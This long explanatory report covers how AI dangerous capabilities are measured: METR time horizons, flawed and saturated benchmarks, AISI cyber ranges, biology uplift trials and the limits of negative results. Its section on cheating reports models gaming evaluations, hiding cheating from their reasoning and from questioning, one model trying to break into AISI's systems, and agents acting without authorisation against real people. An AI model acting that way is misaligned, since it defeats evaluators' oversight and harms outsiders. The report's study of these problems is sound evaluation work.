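Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

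On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to find the slope, and with it the rest of the curve relating task length to success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by a third.

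| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model therefore often fails at tasks much shorter than its time horizon and sometimes succeeds at much longer ones. At 99% reliability, this curve gives a horizon of only about seven seconds, although an estimate that far out depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. Which success rate matters depends on the threat model. A 22% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try a hundred times without being noticed, but it won't be enough for one who gets a single chance.

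People also often misread the hours, which measure how difficult a task is for a person. The model may finish the same task in a few minutes or work on it for days.

### Where the time horizon reached its limit

The shallow slope makes the time horizon very sensitive to small errors. On the curve for Opus 4.5, a shift of 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%, doubles the horizon. METR therefore needs many tasks close to a model's limit to locate it, and in 2026 it no longer had enough. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The enlarged set it had released in January contained 228 tasks, but only five took 16 hours or longer. So few long tasks leave wide uncertainty at the top of the range, such as the 43-point margin for three successes out of five. METR reduces this uncertainty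 by fitting its curve to all the tasks together, but a task that every new model solves does little to distinguish between them.

The effect was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". It was therefore unclear whether progress had sped up or the estimate was high by chance.

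With few hard tasks left, the estimates also depended more on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The fix lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The growth trend was more stable than the individual figures, and METR (2026) found the same doubling time of 196 days since 2019 with both its old and new sets of tasks.

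GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. No statistical correction can settle which estimate to use, because the evaluators first have to decide what should count as a success.

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, presumably because few people would spend weeks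 on a task to provide a baseline. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon was never meant to cover such work, since the original tasks had answers a computer could check.

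OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that its newest agents did worse on real work than a model released almost a year earlier did on METR's tasks of similar length. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the older model, predicts 57% for a three-hour task and 47% for a six-hour one. The agents' success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

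In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a one-week horizon doesn't mean an AI can replace an employee for a week. But METR's hours and the company's may not be equivalent. A contractor new to a program might need four hours for a repair that its regular programmer finishes in one, so METR's tasks could be easier than their times suggest. The data also come from a company measuring its own products.

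The better measure depends on the capability. For the automation of AI research, OpenAI's records are closer to the real activity. Hacking is more like METR's original tasks, because an attacker can usually check whether an attack has worked. Models' weakness at open-ended research is therefore less reassuring about cyberattacks than it may appear.

### Wrong answers and saturated tests

Evaluators also make mistakes in the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known programming test, has 500 problems from real software projects and checks solutions automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores. Because the faulty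 checks can lower scores, no one can tell from a model's total alone whether it is too high or too low.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In June 2026, its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors are easy to overlook while models fail most of the test, because a correct answer marked wrong by a faulty key looks like one more failure. They become obvious once models are good enough that people take it seriously when a model's answer differs from the key. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably contain similar errors, and fewer outsiders can find them because evaluators keep many of the tasks secret.

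By September, the corrected FrontierMath was saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the test to distinguish one that had just mastered the material from one far beyond it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier, which has 43 problems.

Saturation, when models score near a test's maximum, can hide large differences in dangerous capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Despite these similar scores, Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, while Sol never did.

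### When models cheat

A high score can also come from cheating, which AISI defines as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as looking up the solution online or breaking into the software that runs the test. The word doesn't imply that the model means to deceive anyone.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on cyber tasks in which models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Another AI model read the record of every run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI had checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI considers the results a lower limit because the monitor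 misses some cases.

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its capability. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. One model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

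Asking the models about their behaviour didn't reliably reveal the cheating, because they didn't consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning helped only sometimes, since they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI has people review the records behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring for now, but the review takes time, and more capable models may cheat in ways that reviewers miss. Evaluators also have to limit what a model can access during a test. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

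Cheating is especially hard to score in a cyber test because it can demonstrate the kind of skill that makes a model dangerous, whereas stealing the answer to a mathematics problem shows no skill at mathematics. A model that breaks into the computer holding the answer has shown that it can break into a computer, and real attackers don't follow a test's rules. Counting the run as a failure could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, but counting it as a success would exaggerate the model's skill at the intended task. It makes more sense to report the break-in and the result on the intended task separately, along with what the model did.

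### How quickly models completed AISI's cyber ranges

Early in 2026, AISI published tests of seven models on two custom-built ranges. In April, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes as a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that the model performed significantly better than earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

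AISI then built harder ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. A model solved it the first time AISI used the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

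The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that progress since April has been "striking", with no evidence that it will slow down. The jump from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in under eight months supports the claim that progress has been striking. But a range can make progress look more sudden than it is, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they did for the gang attacking the water company. Over ten independent steps, raising a model's chance of success at each step from 70% to 99% raises its overall chance from about 3% to about 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure and Astra's complete success could therefore come from a more gradual improvement in the underlying skills.

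The records of the runs are better evidence of a real change than the scores are. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

These results matter even though AISI had turned off the safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's filters. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

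### From a simulated network to a defended one

A high score on a test like Zero Energy can show that a model has a capability, if evaluators have checked how the model got the score. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that both Astra models, without safeguards or human help, can find and carry out an unplanned attack on a hardened network. AISI concluded that this supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. The test also fills a gap in OpenAI's own evidence because no person helped the models, but it covered only one network, and part of OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems.

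AISI listed many differences between Zero Energy and a real company. Some made the test easier and others probably made it harder.

| Feature of Zero Energy | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Automated protection, but no security team or other response to an attack | Easier |
| One group of Windows protections switched off for technical reasons | Easier |
| A mistake in a router's settings that let models reach protected systems early | Easier than AISI intended |
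| No updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully updated network |
| No neglected old equipment | Harder than in many companies |
| No staff to trick | Harder than in most companies |
| No cloud login services, which most organisations use | Unclear |

The router mistake weakens the claim that the models beat the network as designed. It matters less for the threat model, since real companies make such mistakes too. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

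Haigh cautions that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

The missing security team is the most important difference for well-defended organisations. A company whose staff watch its network around the clock would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra in a typical run, and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy doesn't test whether the models could stay hidden for that long, but Irregular's tests provide some evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded on Zero Energy, scored 52% on tasks that required evading detection, barely better than the 51% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed on Zero Energy.

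## Trials of how much AI helps people

The models that broke into AISI's simulated company network worked alone, so their scores directly measured what they could do. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they already have. A model's score when working alone doesn't measure this.

Models can score much higher on a test alone than novices do with their help. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Novices who used models scored only 28%. They may have had older models, but novices can also ask vague questions or miss wrong answers. Even a perfect answer adds little if the user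 lacks the practical skill to act on it.

### How a trial measures uplift

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with similar people who don't. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The trial took place in Massachusetts, where 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

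The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. Active Site recruited adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were paid volunteers, so they may have been less determined than someone planning an attack.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the comparison group. If participants had chosen their own group, people who were better with technology might have picked the AI group, and researchers could not have separated the effect of their skill from the effect of the model's help.

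The comparison group could use search engines, videos and textbooks. They could also read online forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked all AI tools they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. This comparison suits a threshold like OpenAI's, which uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. To find out whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, researchers would have to give the comparison group the models that people can already use.

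For safety, participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so their expectations couldn't influence the results. Participants knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial.

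Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they could search the data for the most striking result. Before their trial began, Hong and colleagues registered theirs as the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. After the trial, they lowered the standard for virus production because they had supplied too little material to reach the original one, but they did this before learning who was in which group.

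### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the comparison group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
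| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days earlier. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

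Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who failed an early step also missed the later ones.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval also includes no benefit and a slightly lower chance of success.

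The results make a very large average effect unlikely. The 95% interval for the main outcome has an upper limit of 2.62, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase but very little evidence against a doubling.

This holds only for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a laboratory. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since attackers might have better models, more practice or purpose-built tools.

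### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. Participants may also have used the models poorly; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

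Newer models could change the result quickly if wrong answers are the obstacle, but improved written answers will help only a little if the main obstacle is manual skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND analysed what participants asked the models and what they were told (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also show that such advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

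This makes the trial a weaker guide to current models, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial can easily miss a real effect if success is rare. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

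Here *p₁* is the success rate without AI and *p₂* the rate with it. The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. The first part of the formula is 7.84. The expression in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people. The total is about 860, more than five times as many as took part in the 2025 trial.

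| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Doubling a success rate of 20% is much easier to detect than doubling one of 5%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested. With the success rate they saw in the comparison group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

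Easier tasks would make a trial more sensitive, but they might leave out the step that stops attackers. A better compromise is to keep completion of the full sequence as the main outcome and also record progress on the steps, as Hong and colleagues did.

Repeating the trial at the same size could still be useful if newer models help people a lot. METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior authors, gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that would matter for policy. From a baseline of 5%, a trial with about 70 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting that rise. The original trial cost $1.9 million. METR wants such trials about every six months and considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

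### Two proposals for a common method

Earlier studies are hard to compare because researchers gave people different tasks and measured success in different ways. Many also left out basic information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one made its data available.

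Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring "harmful capability uplift" under three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether people add anything or merely pass on the model's answer. The main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how likely success was without AI. The imaginary gang's chance of success, for example, tripled but stayed below 1%. Researchers should therefore report the success rates with and without AI alongside the ratio.

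The ratio is also unreliable in small trials. If nobody succeeds without AI but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made a new threat possible, which is the most serious warning in their proposal. But it could happen by chance. If 5% of people can succeed without AI, a comparison group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time.

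Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power instead of the usual 80%. They suggest a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. If 5% of the control group succeeds, a trial would need about 76 people in each group to detect that increase with 95% power, almost exactly the size of the 2025 trial. To detect a doubling, it would need about 715 in each group. The choice of effect therefore largely determines the cost of a trial, and a fivefold threshold seems too lenient for a very harmful attack.

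Amazon's proposal tries to turn the vague wording of companies' thresholds into a set of tests. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their framework has three kinds of criteria:

- **Participants:** people with a little relevant education but no expertise, except in the nuclear part, which requires no scientific background.
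- **Scope:** plans that cover the main stages of an attack, with weapons capable of causing at least 100 casualties.
- **Significance:** an improvement that is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the grading scale. The improvement must appear both when people write a plan with AI from the start and when they use AI to revise one they wrote without it.

Amazon tried the framework on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. A second group worked only without AI, and a third worked only with it. Experts then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which had involved AI.

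Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift, and the biological plans were the least concerning. In each of the four areas, graders found expert-level instruction in some of the AI-assisted plans, from 19% to 69% depending on the area, so expert-level instruction was not enough to produce material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

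People who revised their plans with AI also had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. Requiring uplift in newly written plans as well reduces this problem, but a second comparison group would have solved it.

The two proposals also differ on how to handle a large number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues apply a strict statistical correction, which prevents a few lucky results from looking like uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting the results with and without them. Reporting both is better suited to a release decision, because a false alarm can lead to more testing, while a danger the trial misses may not be noticed until someone uses the model to cause harm.

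### What cheaper substitutes lose

Written plans are quicker to produce than laboratory results and can cover stages that nobody could safely carry out. But a plan doesn't show whether its author could follow it, and graders have to guess its chance of success. Results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 0.94 from a RAND study with 15 teams and 2.5 from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4. The studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects better AI.

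Single steps are also easier to test, especially on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. According to Gupta and colleagues, the 57 novices used several of the same models as the participants in the laboratory trial. The much larger benefit on a computer therefore probably reflects the tasks more than the models. A test of single steps can show where AI helps, but it can miss a later step that stops most people.

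The cheapest substitute for a trial is to ask experts to predict its result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

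The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. They greatly overestimated what novices could do, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are. But their forecasts imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% imply a doubling. The virologists may have judged the benefit of AI more accurately than the difficulty of the work.

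After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Their earlier errors are a good reason to repeat the trial instead of relying on their new forecast.

### Ethics and secrecy

A realistic trial could teach people dangerous skills. Active Site limited this risk by using harmless materials and keeping the tasks separate, so completing all of them wasn't the same as making a dangerous virus. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers supervised the participants. Amazon's participants did no physical work, but they had to play an attacker, and their plans could be dangerous if leaked.

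Publishing a trial that finds large uplift also carries a risk, because attackers could learn from it that AI is worth using. An advisory board assessed this risk for the laboratory trial and authorised publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial.

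Such reviews are sensible, but if boards approve reassuring results and hold back alarming ones, the published trials will make AI look safer than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to record trials in a secure register before they begin. Authorised reviewers could then see which trials' results were never published, without the methods becoming public.

METR wants researchers to start developing ways to study whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons, which the novice trial didn't test directly. Trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work itself could produce something dangerous.

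## What it shows when a test finds nothing

GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of AISI's simulated company network, and the novices in Active Site's trial completed the core laboratory tasks no more often with AI than without it. Such results don't prove that a model is safe, although a company that wants to release one would like to treat them as proof. AISI learned only that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't take control of the network with the tools, instructions and computing time it had.

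A model that succeeds at a test can do at least that much, so a success sets a lower bound on its capability. Ruling a capability out requires something close to an upper bound, which is a level the model can't exceed whatever anyone does with it.

### How many failures it takes

The easiest part of the problem to measure is luck. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

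(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves a simple approximation that statisticians call the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

| Attempts, all of them failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

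It therefore takes 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the simulated network was $168, and at that price 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Apollo Research hoped that a mature field could show that the chance of a bad outcome is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that for this one test would take 30,000 runs without a success and cost about $5 million.

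Even a 1% success rate may be too high. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show this.

These calculations apply only to the tasks and methods that the evaluators sampled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. The system will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attackers don't draw their tasks from a standard set.

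A test's result depends as much on how the test is run as on the tasks. Suppose a setting in the test software cuts off every answer after one page. A model will then fail all 300 tasks that require a long program, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 1% on its success rate. The model might succeed most of the time if the setting were changed.

### What better elicitation can change

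Evaluators have several ways to get more out of a model:

- **Prompts.** They can ask the model to plan its approach before it writes any code, or show it a solved example.
- **Tools.** They can let it run its code and read the error messages. Researchers call the software that connects a model to its tools, and feeds the results back to it, a scaffold.
- **Computing budget.** They can let it work longer or try more often. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. This helps most when the model can tell which attempt worked, as it often can in hacking.
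- **Further training.** They can train it on examples of the task, which researchers call fine-tuning. They can also use a version without safety training.

A well-known example from 2024 shows how much a model's scaffold can affect its test results. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. After Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, according to Barnett and Thiergart.

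More careful statistics would not have predicted this. If the first test had contained 300 such tasks, the 95% interval around the score of 5% would have run from about 3% to 8%. Such an interval reflects luck in the choice of tasks, but not the effect of a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

More recent studies also find that scores depend on test conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90% on a test of social bias when it chose from a list of answers, and 99% on the same questions without the list. This change is much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's and concerns bias rather than a dangerous skill, but it came from changing only the question format. Earlier research cited in the paper found an effect in the other direction, with accuracy on capability tests falling by about 25 percentage points when models had to write their own answers.

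*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger computing budgets and the chance to resubmit their answers. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used only one scaffold and left out more elaborate ways of searching for a solution. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, responded only weakly to the extra computing. The models may have reached the limit of their medical knowledge, but the AI grader may also have been unable to register further improvement, or the scaffold may have suited the task badly. So even when extra computing stops raising the score, evaluators can't be sure they have found the model's limit.

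For this reason, a score means little without a description of how the evaluators got it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some AI agent tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to another version of the model did.

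For newer models, test results may depend less on the evaluators' skill. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might train future systems specifically to work as agents, which would make their capabilities easier to bring out, but they called this prediction very uncertain. The Astra models fit the prediction fairly well, since they built or repaired their own tools on AISI's simulated network. AISI still treats its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

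### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that no test of a model's behaviour can set an upper bound on its capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. Someone may later find a better prompt, scaffold or training method, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

The model can also learn during a task. A dangerous activity may require six skills, and the model may have four and have nearly mastered the other two. It would fail a test of the whole activity, and perhaps also tests of the two missing skills. But it might learn those from a manual or from its own mistakes while doing the activity. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence that the capability is missing. They think more thorough testing won't solve this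 as long as evaluators judge capabilities only by what a model does.

Whether they are right depends on how often a test would bring out a capability that the model has. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain capability, and then a test finds nothing. If the test would have brought out the capability nine times in ten, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it would have done so only three times in ten, the chance falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. The first result might justify a release, but the second barely changes the estimate. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strong because evaluators rarely know how often their test would bring out the capability.

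Failure can still be strong evidence, and they go too far if they mean that it never is. When several skilled teams have tried everything they know and a model still can't do the easiest parts of an attack, it is very unlikely to manage the whole attack next week. Failure is least informative when a model is close to succeeding, but it is hard to know what counts as close, because GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked far from 71%.

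Coefficient Giving made a more modest request, for reliable upper bounds on what AI agents can do "within available budgets". For example, researchers might conclude that nobody using the methods known in December 2026, and spending up to $10,000, is likely to get a given model to complete a given attack. Such a bound would be useful for a release decision, but it would expire when methods improved or computing got cheaper. To set it, researchers would have to learn how much each kind of elicitation usually improves a model's performance and when extra effort stops helping. They would also have to decide which advances are large enough to require a new test of a model already in use. Coefficient Giving listed all of these as open questions.

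### When evaluators have more access than attackers

The argument about upper bounds has a good reply, which Barnett and Thiergart partly accept. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to know what attackers could get a model to do, not the most it could ever do. If the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's capabilities and still find nothing dangerous, attackers will probably find nothing either.

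Evaluators can have large advantages over attackers. They can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, while the public gets a filtered version that the company monitors. A gang like the one in the water-company example would not have the access or skill to compete with a good evaluation team, so a careful test that finds nothing is real evidence of safety against such a gang.

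The argument that evaluators have better access than attackers fails once attackers have the model itself. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, attackers have nearly the same access as the evaluators, and they have years to find better methods. Anyone who stole the weights would have the same advantages, so a company that relies on its evaluators' superior access must also show that it can protect the weights from theft. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who thought in 2024 that a determined state could steal them.

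States are a problem even without theft, because some have more money and specialist knowledge than any evaluation team. The size of that advantage is secret, so evaluators can't easily show that their own efforts exceed a state's. This mattered less when models were weaker than human experts, since a state with good hackers had little reason to spend months trying to get an attack out of a chatbot. Barnett and Thiergart expected this to change once a model offered new abilities or large savings. That has probably now happened for cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded cheaply on AISI's hardened network.

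Evaluators also have to think of every route an attacker might find. There are few evaluation teams and potentially very many attackers, and only one attacker has to come up with a better method. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 missed important routes or failed to bring out some capabilities. They thought the reply could work in principle but didn't yet in practice.

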